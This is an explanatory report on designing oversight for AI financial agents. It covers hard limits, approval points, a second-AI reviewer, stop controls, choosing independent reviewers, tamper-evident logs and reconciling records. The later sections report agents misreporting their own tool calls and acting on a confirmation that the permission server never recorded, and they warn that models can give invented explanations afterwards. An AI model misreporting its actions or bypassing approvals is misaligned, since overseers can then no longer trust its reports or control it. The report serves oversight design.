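On 10 March 2026, one of Aave's hard limits helped cause a loss. Borrowers on Aave deposit one cryptocurrency as collateral for a loan in another. If the collateral loses too much value, anyone may repay some of the loan and take collateral worth slightly more in return. This is called liquidation. Many borrowers had deposited wstETH, a token that earns rewards and so slowly rises in value against ether, the main currency of the Ethereum blockchain.

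To stop an attacker from faking a sudden jump in that value, Aave puts a ceiling on the exchange rate it will accept:

ceiling = earlier rate + (growth allowed per second × seconds since the earlier rate)

An automated program run by Chaos Labs updated the earlier rate and its date. The published accounts describe a program that calculated settings and do not suggest that a language model chose them. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026), the program tried to set the stored rate to about 1.2282, the rate from seven days before. A hard limit allowed the stored rate to rise by only 3% every three days, so it went from 1.1572 to 1.1919. The date had no matching limit and moved to seven days before, as planned. The formula then added one week's growth to a rate that was much too low, which gave a ceiling of about 1.1939. Aave therefore valued wstETH about 2.85% below its real exchange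 rate.

A single faulty update affected two of Aave's markets because both used the same price feed, as the *Risk Agents maintenance proposal* had pointed out. Liquidators took 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. The liquidations totalled $26 million. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) describes this as the accounts' combined loss, but the liquidators had repaid about the same amount of the accounts' debt.

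The borrowers' actual loss was about $1 million. LlamaRisk, another risk company that works for Aave, calculated $1.03 million in a report from the same day, *wstETH Chaos Labs Risk Oracle Failure* (2026), but later deferred to Chaos Labs' account of the incident. TokenLogic's *[Direct To AIP] wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement* (2026) proposed that the DAO refund about 513 ether, worth about $1.06 million at that day's price. Funds recovered from companies that had profited reduced the DAO's own share to about 317 ether.

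The companies agree on how the failure happened but disagree about where the fault lay. Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for operating the program, but described the failure as a narrow edge case that arose because nobody had updated the stored rate for over a year. LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) replied that the 3% limit was fixed and known, so the program should have allowed for it. LlamaRisk seems right, though it had an interest in the dispute because it was asking for the power to co-sign future updates.

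A stop control would not have helped, because LlamaRisk counted 47 liquidations, all within about two minutes. Chaos Labs confirmed that it had paused its updates almost an hour and a half after the error, and Aave's price was wrong for over four hours.

Testing the update before it went live would have caught the mistake. LlamaRisk suggested running each update on a copy of the blockchain and checking that the ceiling stays above the current exchange rate, and Chaos Labs said it was adding a check on the ceiling to its own process. Some forum users also asked for an automatic pause on liquidations after an unusual fall in the ceiling. Chaos Labs objected that the ceiling must sometimes sit below the reported rate to reject a manipulated price, so a pause could interfere with that protection.

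LlamaRisk more generally advised asking, before approving an agent, what would happen if it made the most extreme change its limits permit. The foundation can work this out from its own table. If pointless trading costs 0.2% in fees and price differences, trading $7 million in a day would lose $14,000. Payments to the wrong students and suppliers could reach $200,000 in a month. Payments therefore need tighter controls than trading, even though they are a small part of the money moved.

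### Choosing approval points

Hard limits should block actions the agent must never take, while approval points are for actions that are sometimes right. Most firms would probably start with a dollar threshold.

Suppose 3% of the foundation's transactions exceed the $25,000 approval threshold. The finance director would review 120 requests a month, which would take 20 hours at ten minutes each. If 25% exceed $5,000, lowering the threshold to that amount would raise her workload to 1,000 requests and about 167 hours a month, roughly a full-time job. At the assumed $80 an hour, the yearly cost would rise from $19,200 to $160,000, or 8% of what the foundation pays out. She would also be more likely to start approving requests out of habit.

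The extra checks are more worthwhile when a mistake is harder to undo. Ten minutes of her time costs about $13. If reversing a wrong $10,000 trade costs 1%, or $100, checking such trades saves money only if more than about 13 in 100 are faulty, even if she catches every fault. If a wrong $10,000 payment is lost completely, checking saves money when as few as one in 750 is faulty. A single threshold for trades and payments is therefore a poor choice. It would also send her almost only trades, because scholarship instalments are only about $300 each and most invoices are smaller.

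The foundation could instead require consent for any payment above $2,000, any payment to a new account or one whose bank details have changed, and any trade above $25,000. It could also require consent before total trading exceeds $2 million in a day. Under this last rule, the finance director would review the $3 million share sale as one plan, including the agent's reasons for selling and what it will buy. Even if the review took half an hour, it would be quicker than checking 200 small orders.

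Each approval should apply to a stated amount and recipient, and it should expire after a fixed time. If the finance director does not answer, the system should treat the request as refused. She should see the custodian's figures beside the agent's explanation, because the explanation may contain the same error as the request.

New agents should be overseen more strictly at first. Chaos Labs' program made its faulty change in its first update, about two hours after its authorisation took effect. For an earlier system in which people made the updates, BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation* planned for a second company to take part during the first month or two as extra protection. The foundation could use the $5,000 threshold for its agent's first month and then move to $25,000. This would take a one-time extra 147 hours, which would cost about $12,000.

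### Multi-signature wallets and timelocks

Banks can require two people to authorise a payment, and a multi-signature wallet serves the same purpose for money on a blockchain. An ordinary wallet has one private key, a secret number that authorises transfers, and whoever has the key controls the money. A multi-signature wallet is a program that releases money only when a set number of keyholders sign the same transaction. If it requires three signatures out of five, a thief with one key cannot take anything, and the group can lose two keys without losing access to its funds.

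An agent can hold one of the five keys and prepare and sign transactions, but two people must also sign before the money moves. This is too slow for hundreds of transactions a day, so a DAO with $50 million might keep $48 million in the shared wallet and give the agent $2 million in a separate one, which the keyholders refill when necessary. The balance of the separate wallet is also a hard limit on the agent's total spending between refills.

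Multi-signature wallets fail if one person controls several keys, or if the signers do not understand what they are signing. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, after altering the web page its signers used to check a transaction. Signers should check the recipient and amount on a separate device.

A timelock can hold a signed transaction in a public queue for, say, 48 hours, which gives a person with the right to cancel it time to do so, provided someone checks the queue. Even a one-hour timelock would have given Lobstar Wilde's owner a chance to cancel the transfer, if he had been watching.

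The delay can also do harm. If the price of a borrower's collateral is falling, an agent may need to repay part of the loan within minutes to avoid liquidation. A group can exempt actions that reduce risk, such as repaying its own debts, and keep the delay for transfers to new recipients and for changes to the agent's limits.

### Using a second AI as a check

Even with sensible approval points, most of the foundation's transactions happen without a person looking at them first. A second AI system could check all of them cheaply. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (Pishehvar, 2026) describes a design for individual investors in which one AI model proposes trades and a separate language model reviews them.

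The reviewer can look up news, company earnings dates and recent prices. It can flag a trade or change a proposed purchase or sale to "hold", but it cannot propose a trade of its own, turn a purchase into a sale or loosen a limit. The most important rules forbid a trade if the share has moved by 10% or more in ten days or the company reports earnings within two trading days. Ordinary code repeats the price-move calculation, and its result takes precedence if the language model's differs. Separate hard limits include a default maximum of $5,000 per order and a halt after a set daily loss.

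Restricting the reviewer in this way means that an attacker who fools it cannot use it to start a payment or a trade. But blocking can still cause harm. The foundation's agent needs to sell shares after prices have risen sharply, and the 10% rule could stop it from selling the shares that have risen most. If the reviewer blocks a sale before the scholarship date, the foundation could also be left short of cash.

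The design also depends on the investor, who must confirm every trade. If the reviewer breaks down, proposed trades continue without its review. Pishehvar calls this fail-safe because a broken reviewer cannot give the trading model any new powers. That is reasonable in his design, where the investor's confirmation and the hard limits still apply. It would be much less safe at the foundation, where most trades have no human check, so a failed or incomplete review there should send the transaction to the finance director.

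A more basic objection is that similar models make similar mistakes. Suppose 40 of the foundation's 4,000 monthly transactions are faulty and the reviewer catches 90% of the faults it can recognise. If it can recognise all 40, it misses four. If half of the faults come from a mistake both models make, such as accepting a forged invoice as real, it misses those 20 and two of the others. It then misses 22 of the 40, even though it catches 90% in tests on faults that only the first model makes.

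There is some evidence for this concern in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), in which Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Because it comes from test questions rather than payments, the 60% figure is a poor guide to how many faulty transactions a reviewer would miss, but buying the second model from another supplier is not enough to make it independent.

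The trading model in Pishehvar's design is not a language model. It learned by trial and error on market data, so it and its reviewer may share fewer mistakes than two language models would. He reports no test of this. The application had not yet handled real customers' money, so there is no evidence of how often the reviewer blocks good or bad trades.

For the foundation, giving the reviewer different information probably matters more than using a different model. The reviewer could compare an invoice with the purchase order and the supplier's past bank details, without seeing the agent's explanation. A second AI used this way is worth having as an extra filter, but it should not replace a hard limit or a person's approval of a large payment.

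### Holding and using the stop control

How much the stop control can save depends on how fast the agent can move money and how long people take to notice the problem, decide to act and make the stop take effect. If the agent can move $200,000 a minute and people need 15 minutes, $3 million, or 6% of the foundation's money, is at risk before the stop works.

Slowing the agent down is cheaper than hiring someone to watch a screen, though hiring someone might shorten the reaction time. The $3 million share sale and the $2.85 million bond purchase together need about $225,000 of trading every 15 minutes over a six-and-a-half-hour US trading day. The $300,000 limit in the foundation's table allows this and cuts the exposure to 0.6% of the fund. The fund would not lose all of the exposed money, since someone can sell shares bought by mistake.

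The finance director holds the foundation's stop control and needs a named deputy for when she is asleep or on holiday. Both need access to the broker and the bank so that they can cancel the agent's credentials without asking the investment firm. Messaging the agent to stop is not enough, because a faulty agent may not act on the message. The investment firm should be able to stop the agent too, but only the foundation should be able to restart it.

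Staff also need written rules for when to use the stop control. Knight had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians tried to repair the software while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. The foundation could tell its staff to stop the agent whenever the agent's record of holdings differs from the custodian's by more than $50,000, and to look for the cause afterwards. Staff should not have to prove that something is wrong before they press the button, or be blamed for a false alarm.

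Stopping the agent leaves its positions unchanged, which can itself cause a loss. When Knight stopped sending orders, it still had $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. The foundation's risk is smaller. If a stop delays the $2.85 million bond purchase and bond prices rise by 1% in the meantime, the foundation pays $28,500 more.

Stopping an agent is more dangerous if it borrows or hedges (holds one position to offset the risk of another). Suppose an agent buys $10 million of shares and plans to hedge them by selling $10 million of borrowed shares in a similar fund. If someone stops it between the two trades and the shares fall by 4%, the owner loses $400,000, which the second trade was meant to offset. An agent stopped during a price fall also cannot add collateral to a loan, so the lender may sell the collateral it already holds.

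For this reason, a stop control should have at least two settings. One blocks everything, for cases where a thief may have taken over the agent or nobody can tell what it is doing. The other cancels unfilled orders and blocks new risks, but lets a named person complete a hedge, repay a loan or release payments that are due. The foundation's bank should keep a separate list of upcoming scholarship payments so that the finance director can send them herself. She should test both settings on a quiet day with a few small orders open, to find out which orders the broker cancels and how long it takes.

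## Choosing, paying and removing the reviewers

The foundation's auditor and review panel have to judge the investment firm, and sometimes the trustees who hired it. Anyone who can choose these reviewers, cut their pay or dismiss them has some influence over what they find. Economists call it capture when reviewers come to serve the party they are supposed to check. Capture rarely requires a bribe, because the hope of more work is often enough to cause it.

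### Who appoints them

| Who appoints | What this offers | How capture is likely to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Knows the system and can hire quickly | Rehires lenient reviewers |
| Asset owner | Has its own money at stake | Avoids reviewers who might criticise its own supervision |
| Regulator or court | Has legal authority and earns no fee | Officials depend on the industry for expertise or later jobs |
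| Outside appointing body | Neither side picks its own judge | The body wants repeat business from operators |
| Vote | Gives a say to the people who bear the losses | Large holders decide, especially when few people vote |
| Random draw | Nobody can pick a friend for a particular case | Whoever compiles the list fills it with friends |
| The panel itself | New members owe nothing to either side | Members choose people who think as they do |

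The asset owner seems the natural choice to appoint the foundation's auditor, just as Norway's finance ministry appoints the ethics council of the country's oil fund. But the trustees also have a duty to review the investment firm's work. If an auditor finds that the agent spent three months paying students who had left university, she has also found that the trustees did not notice. She may play down their lapse if they alone decide whether to rehire her.

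Regulators and courts usually appoint reviewers only after something has gone wrong. The SEC's settlement with Knight Capital, for example, required the firm to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The firm usually picks and pays the consultant in such settlements, and the SEC's staff can object to the choice.

An arbitration institution could appoint the panel for a fee, but the investment firm might bring it a case every year and the foundation might only ever bring one. That difference in experience seems to matter. *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2018) studied about 9,000 disputes between US brokerage firms and their customers. Both sides received a randomly generated list of arbitrators and had a say in who heard the case. Arbitrators who tended to favour the industry were still 40% more likely to be selected, apparently because the firms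 knew more about the arbitrators than their customers did.

A random draw therefore works best if neither side can change the result without proving a conflict of interest. It also matters who is on the list. If four of the 20 people on it would favour the investment firm, a randomly drawn panel of three has a majority for the firm about 9% of the time. If the firm gets enough friends onto the list to make up ten of the 20, this rises to 50%. Some blockchain juries have a related problem, because people who deposit more tokens are more likely to be selected.

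DAOs usually decide by vote, and a member's influence normally depends on how many tokens they own. *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback* (Weiss, 2026) describes how the prediction market Polymarket sends disputed bets to a vote of another network's token holders. Anyone with tokens can vote, but a small group of large holders often determines the result. Low turnout increases their influence. If only 40% of tokens are used to vote, someone with 30% of all tokens can cast three-quarters of the votes. A DAO could bar the operator from voting on its own reviewers, but it may not know which pseudonymous accounts belong to the operator.

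### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on appointing and paying auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

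The system already had the safeguards most people would propose first. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, and an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system. They assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The more accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

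At plants that still chose their own auditors, 7% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit. When the colleges measured the same plants, 59% of readings were above it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut such false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

About six months after the last audits, the plants in the reformed system were also polluting less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

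Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the reformed system. This suggests that the auditors' incentives mattered more than their characters. It is harder to tell which incentive mattered most, because Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together. Paying auditors for accuracy probably had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped when it began. But it began at all the reformed plants at the same time, so other changes could have contributed.

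### What carries over to financial agents

The foundation could copy the repeat checks cheaply. If its auditor reads 200 decision records each quarter, a second firm could re-examine 40 of them in 20 hours, which would cost $3,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. Repeat checks should also be more reliable in finance, because a factory's emissions may have changed ten days later but the custodian's record of a payment will be the same.

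When the foundation pays auditors for accuracy, it should count missed faults and false alarms separately. The formula in Gujarat averaged the differences between readings, so an auditor who overstated one pollutant and understated another could still score well. The foundation should also limit accuracy pay to questions with a clear answer, such as whether the agent paid an invoice twice. Two honest auditors may disagree about whether low-rated bonds suit a mandate to preserve capital, and if their pay depended on agreeing, both would tend to give the conventional answer.

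Random assignment is harder for a single foundation. In Gujarat the regulator could impose the system on hundreds of plants, and more than 30 audit firms worked there each year. A foundation with one audit contract cannot offer auditors steady work or compare them on enough cases to rank them fairly. Twenty foundations could share a list of auditors and a common fund to pay them, or a regulator could run the list.

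The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator had cut off power or water to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment, so owners had good reason to fear an honest report. The agent has no such reason, and the investment firm will have one only if it can lose fees or the contract over a bad audit. Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors.

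### Canada's review committees

Since 2006, a Canadian rule called National Instrument 81-107 has required publicly offered investment funds to have something close to the foundation's panel. Each fund's independent review committee decides conflicts of interest that the fund's manager refers to it, according to FCAA's *81-107*, a summary by Saskatchewan's financial regulator. A conflict arises if, for example, the manager wants the fund to buy shares in the manager's parent company.

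A committee has at least three members, all of whom must be independent of the manager, the fund and related companies. The manager appoints the first members. The committee then fills its own vacancies, and the manager appoints members again only if none are left. Terms last from one to three years. A member can serve for more than six years in total only if the manager agrees, which gives the manager some influence over members who want to stay longer.

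The fund pays the committee's members. The manager sets the first members' pay, and the committee sets pay from then on. A majority of the other members can dismiss a member, as can the fund's investors at a special meeting, but the manager cannot do so alone.

The committee's power depends on the type of conflict of interest. The manager needs the committee's approval for certain trades between funds it runs, for buying securities of related companies, and for some purchases of new securities that a related dealer is helping to sell. A companion rule requires the committee's approval before a fund changes its auditor, which makes it harder to replace an auditor for asking difficult questions. In other conflicts, such as how the manager divides a popular investment among its clients, the committee only gives a recommendation. The manager may go against it, but the committee can require the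 manager to notify investors first.

Committees can give a standing instruction that permits a type of transaction on stated conditions, and review that instruction at least once a year, rather than examine every transaction. This would suit an AI agent well. The foundation's panel could let its agent convert currencies through a bank related to the investment firm if the rate is within 0.05% of the market rate and the monthly total is below $500,000. The order gateway could check both conditions, so the foundation could lose at most $250 a month to a poor rate.

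The main weakness is that the manager decides what to refer. Using an agent makes this worse, because the investment firm may not realise its agent has started buying a related company's bonds. The foundation could avoid this by giving the gateway a list of related companies and having it send any matching order to the panel.

Ontario's and Quebec's regulators reviewed the committees and published guidance on 21 March 2024, as Mondaq's *The Canadian Securities Administrators Issues Guidance For Independent Review Committees* (2024) reports. The topics included term limits, diversity and the scope of the committees' reviews, according to JD Supra. But such a review cannot show what would have happened to investors without the committees, and nobody seems to have tested the committees in an experiment like Gujarat's.

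Some related evidence comes from US mutual funds, whose boards approve the manager's fees. In *Board Structure and Fee-Setting in the U.S. Mutual Fund Industry*, Tufano and Sevick (1997) found lower fees at funds with a larger share of independent directors, and some evidence of higher fees at funds that paid those directors relatively well. These are only correlations, and expensive managers might pay everyone more, but the results are still a reason to be wary of letting an operator set a reviewer's pay.

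### Planning for reviewers who fail

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues that designers of oversight should expect overseers to be incompetent or badly motivated at times. Democracies make a similar assumption when they limit terms of office and let courts overrule governments. Laux derives six principles from this idea. They are meant mainly for public bodies and rest more on political theory than on experiments, but they cover most of what the foundation has to decide.

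Laux's principle of justification requires whoever sets up oversight to give reasons for it and show that the overseers are competent. The skills they need depend on the job. Laux notes that a doctor who uses an AI system in a hospital must know medicine, while advanced statistics may matter more for the system's auditor. The foundation's auditor mainly needs to be good with data. Its panel could have one member who knows investment, one who knows charity law and one who knows how AI agents fail. Many people who know how AI agents fail work for AI companies or hope to. If the foundation cannot find someone independent, it could hire an expert to advise the panel without a vote.

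Periodical mandates (fixed terms followed by rotation) give auditors less reason to please a client, but they also remove people who have learned how the system works. If a new auditor needs 40 hours to learn the foundation's system, at $150 an hour, each change costs $6,000, or $1,500 a year with a four-year term. The term should not be renewable. Gujarat's three-year limit suggests that rotation does little if the next auditor also depends on the client's goodwill. Panel members could serve three years each, with one seat changing every year, so that two members always remember earlier cases.

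Laux's third principle, collective decisions, makes it harder for one corrupt or mistaken person to determine the outcome. The fourth, limited competence, means limited powers. For example, neither the foundation's auditor nor its panel should be able to trade. Laux also wants several oversight bodies with comparable technical skills, so that they can check each other.

Justiciability and accountability mean people can challenge bad oversight through complaints, appeals or the courts. A student whose scholarship the agent wrongly stopped should be able to complain if the auditor ignored the error. Transparency, the last principle, requires overseers to explain their methods and results in terms ordinary people can follow. The foundation could also publish its reviewers' names, fees and other clients, and the reason for any dismissal.

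Under these principles, the foundation must still define a conflict of interest. A reviewer who doesn't work for the investment firm might still own shares in it, want a job with its AI supplier or have a brother among the trustees. The foundation could exclude trustees' close relatives and anyone who has owned part of either business or done paid work for it in the past three years. It should also name a substitute for each panel member. Otherwise the investment firm could stall a case by giving work to a member's employer, which would force that member to step aside.

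Panel members paid only by the day have a reason to prolong cases, and members paid only a flat annual fee have a reason to do very little. The foundation could combine the two by paying each member $5,000 a year plus $1,500 for each day spent on a case. With two three-day cases a year, the panel would cost $42,000, about 2% of what the foundation pays out. The foundation should put a year's fees into a separate account in advance, much as Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust, so that nobody can stop payment during an unwelcome case. Reviewers should not receive a share of the fund's returns, because they might then overlook a breach that made money.

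The trustees should be able to remove a panel member only for reasons the rules already list, such as a hidden conflict of interest or repeated absence. Someone outside both the foundation and the investment firm should confirm the removal. The removal should normally wait until any open case is over, unless the misconduct affects that case.

### Truth Terminal's foundation

Appointing reviewers is harder when assets are treated as an AI agent's own but legally belong to someone else. Truth Terminal is an AI chatbot that attracted attention in October 2024, after people donated cryptocurrency to its wallet. Pandey (2025), in *Truth Terminal Foundation Brings Independent AI to Crypto*, reports that its creator, Andy Ayrey, was legally responsible for the wallet, the intellectual property and the chatbot's overall management. Existing law treated the cryptocurrency as his personal property,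 according to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*.

In January 2025 Ayrey announced a non-profit foundation to take over these responsibilities. The foundation can hire staff and buy computer hardware. Ayrey's goal for the year was to make Truth Terminal a "sovereign, independent entity".

But the published accounts of the launch do not identify who appoints the foundation's directors or who can remove them. Ayrey also helps to shape the chatbot's behaviour by selecting among branches of its output, as he explains in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. If he also appoints the directors, he is choosing the people who oversee him as the chatbot's operator.

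A sale of some of Truth Terminal's assets that month shows why independent directors would be useful. Ayrey said that the private sale of Fartcoin, a cryptocurrency, was conditional on the tokens being "held responsibly" (Jakobson, *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*). An independent director could have asked who would enforce that condition. According to IQ.wiki, the proceeds could go towards buying more of another token, GOAT. Any director who already owned GOAT would have had a conflict of interest, since the purchase could raise its price.

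Btrust, a non-profit that funds Bitcoin development in Africa and India, separated its founders from its governance more clearly. Jack Dorsey and Jay-Z endowed it in 2021 with 500 bitcoin, then worth about $24.5 million, and deliberately stayed out of running it, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Btrust appoints new board of directors*. The first board built up the organisation and handed over to a successor board. Truth Terminal's foundation could do the same, with Ayrey appointing only the first directors. A bad board that chooses its own successors may choose equally bad ones, so someone outside should be able to remove directors for misconduct.

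### How many members a panel needs

A panel can be more accurate than any of its members, as the French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose a case has two possible rulings and only one is right. If each member is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, the chance that a majority of five is right is:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The three terms give the chances that exactly three, four or five members are right. If each member is right 70% of the time, these are about 31%, 36% and 17%, so the majority is right 84% of the time. A panel of three would be right 78% of the time, and a panel of seven 87%.

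This only works if members are right more often than not. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority vote of five members is right only 32% of the time, so the foundation would do better with a single member. Sensible people could be wrong that often if they saw only the investment firm's version of events.

At three days per case, moving from three members to five also costs an extra $9,000 and raises accuracy by about five percentage points. That is worthwhile if a wrong ruling would cost the foundation more than about $170,000. Three members are therefore enough for most of its disputes, and it could add two more when millions of dollars are at stake.

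Shared errors remove much of the gain. Suppose that in a quarter of cases all five members rely on the same misleading report and reach the wrong answer. If each member is still right 70% of the time overall, each must be right about 93% of the time in the other cases. The majority is then right about 75% of the time, only five points better than one member alone, and adding members could not raise this above 75%. Laux also warns that discussion can amplify a group's errors, so members should write down a provisional view before they talk.

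Larger panels offer some protection against capture. Suppose the investment firm deserves to lose a case, one panel member always votes for the firm, and the others are each right 70% of the time. A panel of three then reaches the right ruling 49% of the time, and a panel of five 65%. If the firm has captured two of the five, the figure falls to 34%, so a larger panel does little to help a foundation that lets the firm choose two of the panel's members.

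## The records and access that reviewers need

Even a competent, independent auditor can assess only the information she has access to. If she asks in April why the agent paid a printing company in March, the investment firm's staff may not know, because the agent handled the invoice. She has to reconstruct the payment from records made at the time, since nobody can reliably create them afterwards. The foundation and the investment firm therefore need to agree, before the agent starts work, on what each decision record will contain.

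### What a decision record must contain

A stranger should be able to work out from the record what the agent did, what information it had and who allowed it to act. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) propose eight fields for this, covering the proposed action, the rule checks, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the software versions, and any other agent that delegated the task. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds details that matter for financial actions, such as the value, the counterparty and whether anyone can reverse the action.

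Here is a record for an invented payment of $2,400, which needed consent because it was above the foundation's $2,000 threshold.

| Field | Entry | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Agent version 3.2; model version of 14 January | Operator's system |
| Instructions | Version 18, based on version 4 of the mandate | Operator's system |
| Data seen | Invoice 2086; purchase order 512; cash balance of $2,481,300 | Logging program |
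| Tool calls | 10:01:40 open invoice; 10:01:52 get balance; 10:02:05 request payment of $2,400 to Harbour Printing, account ending 4471 | Logging program |
| Stated reason | Invoice matches the purchase order and is due on 12 March | Agent |
| Permission | Mandate clause 6 (running costs); account on approved list; payment under $10,000; monthly total of $124,050, under $200,000 | Gateway |
| Approval | Finance director, 9 March, 10:31:20, for this amount and account | Approval system |
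| Order | Payment order 88213 to the bank, 10:31:22 | Gateway |
| Settlement | Debit of $2,400 at 14:05; reversible only if the recipient agrees | Bank, as custodian |

A logging program sits between the agent and its tools and copies every message that passes between them. The agent writes only one part of the record, its stated reason. The record lists the agent's request separately from the gateway's order, because a fault can arise between the two.

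Reviewers need version numbers because the firm can rewrite the agent's instructions, and a supplier can change its model without notice. The operator should also store a copy of the invoice, since a link may later lead to a different document.

The record of a trade should include the alternatives to it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a label showing only the option the software selected leaves out the alternatives, constraints and evidence available at the time. In the dispute over low-rated bonds, the panel would want to know which other bonds the agent had considered. It would also want the clause of the mandate that permitted the purchase, a field that *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) includes for every decision.

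Reviewers also need records of blocked actions. If an agent tries 40 times to pay an unlisted account and is blocked each time, none of the attempts will appear on the bank statement.

Buying a system that follows a published standard may not give reviewers the records they need. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft on agent permissions from the IETF, a body that develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient, so a log could meet that minimum without showing whom the foundation paid.

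Separate fields also make records much easier to search. In tests on artificial data, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that a plain text search for rule checks returned about 76 irrelevant results for each relevant one, while a search of structured fields returned no irrelevant results.

### Protecting the records

The investment firm might be tempted to change the agent's records after an expensive mistake. It should store them on a separate system where neither the agent nor the engineers who maintain it can edit them.

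A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and changing one character of the data produces a completely different code. In the chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. If someone changes the amount in record 500 from $2,400 to $240, that record's hash no longer matches the copy in record 501. Updating record 501 to match creates a mismatch in record 502, and so on to the end of the log.

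Someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from record 500 onwards. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, notes that only a hash kept outside the system exposes such a rewrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) adds that if the operator runs the log, reviewers still have to trust the operator. The investment firm should therefore regularly send its latest hash to the auditor. She can later check the log against that hash without having received any of the foundation's data.

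Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a blockchain instead. Their system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, with no false alarms, and publishing cost $2.30 per 100,000 log entries. The foundation would pay about $11 a year if each of its transactions produced ten entries. The system publishes a hash after every 100 entries, or about every 25 minutes at the foundation, so an intruder could still rewrite the most recent entries unnoticed. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when the parties have not agreed on someone neutral to hold the hashes. A blockchain could suit a DAO with pseudonymous members, but the foundation already has an auditor and could email the hashes to her.

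An intact hash chain can still contain false entries or lack important ones. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that their recorder captures every event. If the agent pays someone without going through the logging program, the payment will be missing from the log even though every hash matches.

### Comparing them with outside records

The auditor can find payments missing from the agent's log by reconciling its decision records with the custodian's own data, item by item. She needs to check in both directions, because a decision record with no matching debit may describe a payment that never happened, and a debit with no decision record is a payment the log missed. If the log shows 600 payments in March and the custodian's data shows 601, she can't find the extra payment by reading the log alone.

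The bank should send its data directly to the auditor. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. The *Financial Times* reported that Wirecard's auditor had for years relied on documents from the company and a trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore for confirmation.

The auditor should compare the gateway's orders with the broker's list of completed and cancelled orders. She can check the cash and holdings with the custodian a day later, when the trades have settled. A DAO's auditor can read transfers on the blockchain without asking anyone. But the blockchain identifies accounts by address, not by owner, and it may show only deposits and withdrawals if the agent trades on an exchange.

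Agents can also misreport their own tool calls. In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) describe an agent from their work at Oracle that reported searching the Montreal region when it had searched Ashburn. They compare the agent's account with logs from programs it cannot alter and score how well the two match. A similar error at the foundation would be an agent reporting that it had bought government bonds when it had ordered corporate ones.

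Approvals need the same check. In a teaching example invented by Zhao, an agent emails a document to a journalist after a user clicks "confirm" in its chat window. The agent's log shows the confirmation, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of one for that email. Zhao restates the firm's claim that a person approved every external email as a precise rule, and under that rule the claim is false. The foundation's auditor should likewise look for the finance director's consent in the approval system, not in the agent's log.

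Zhao recommends deciding which records will settle a claim, and who must write them, before looking at any results. Suppose an investment firm claims that its finance director approved every payment above $2,000 in March. A single unapproved payment above that amount would disprove the claim. To confirm it, the auditor needs a complete list of the month's payments and an approval for each one above $2,000. If the approval system has lost an hour of data that she needs, and no known payment disproves the claim, she has to name the missing data and report that she cannot decide whether the claim is true.

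### How far to trust the agent's reasons

The same trade can be sensible or worrying depending on why the agent made it. Vispute and Kadam point out that an agent can make identical tool calls in two runs for different reasons. The foundation's agent might buy low-rated bonds because the scholarships need more income, or because a bond dealer recommended them in a marketing email.

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* distinguishes this evidence, recorded at the time, from the reasons a model gives when asked afterwards. A model asked in April about a decision made in March can read the March record and produce an explanation that fits it, whether or not that was the real reason. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) warn that a model's plausible explanation may have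 no connection with the truth.

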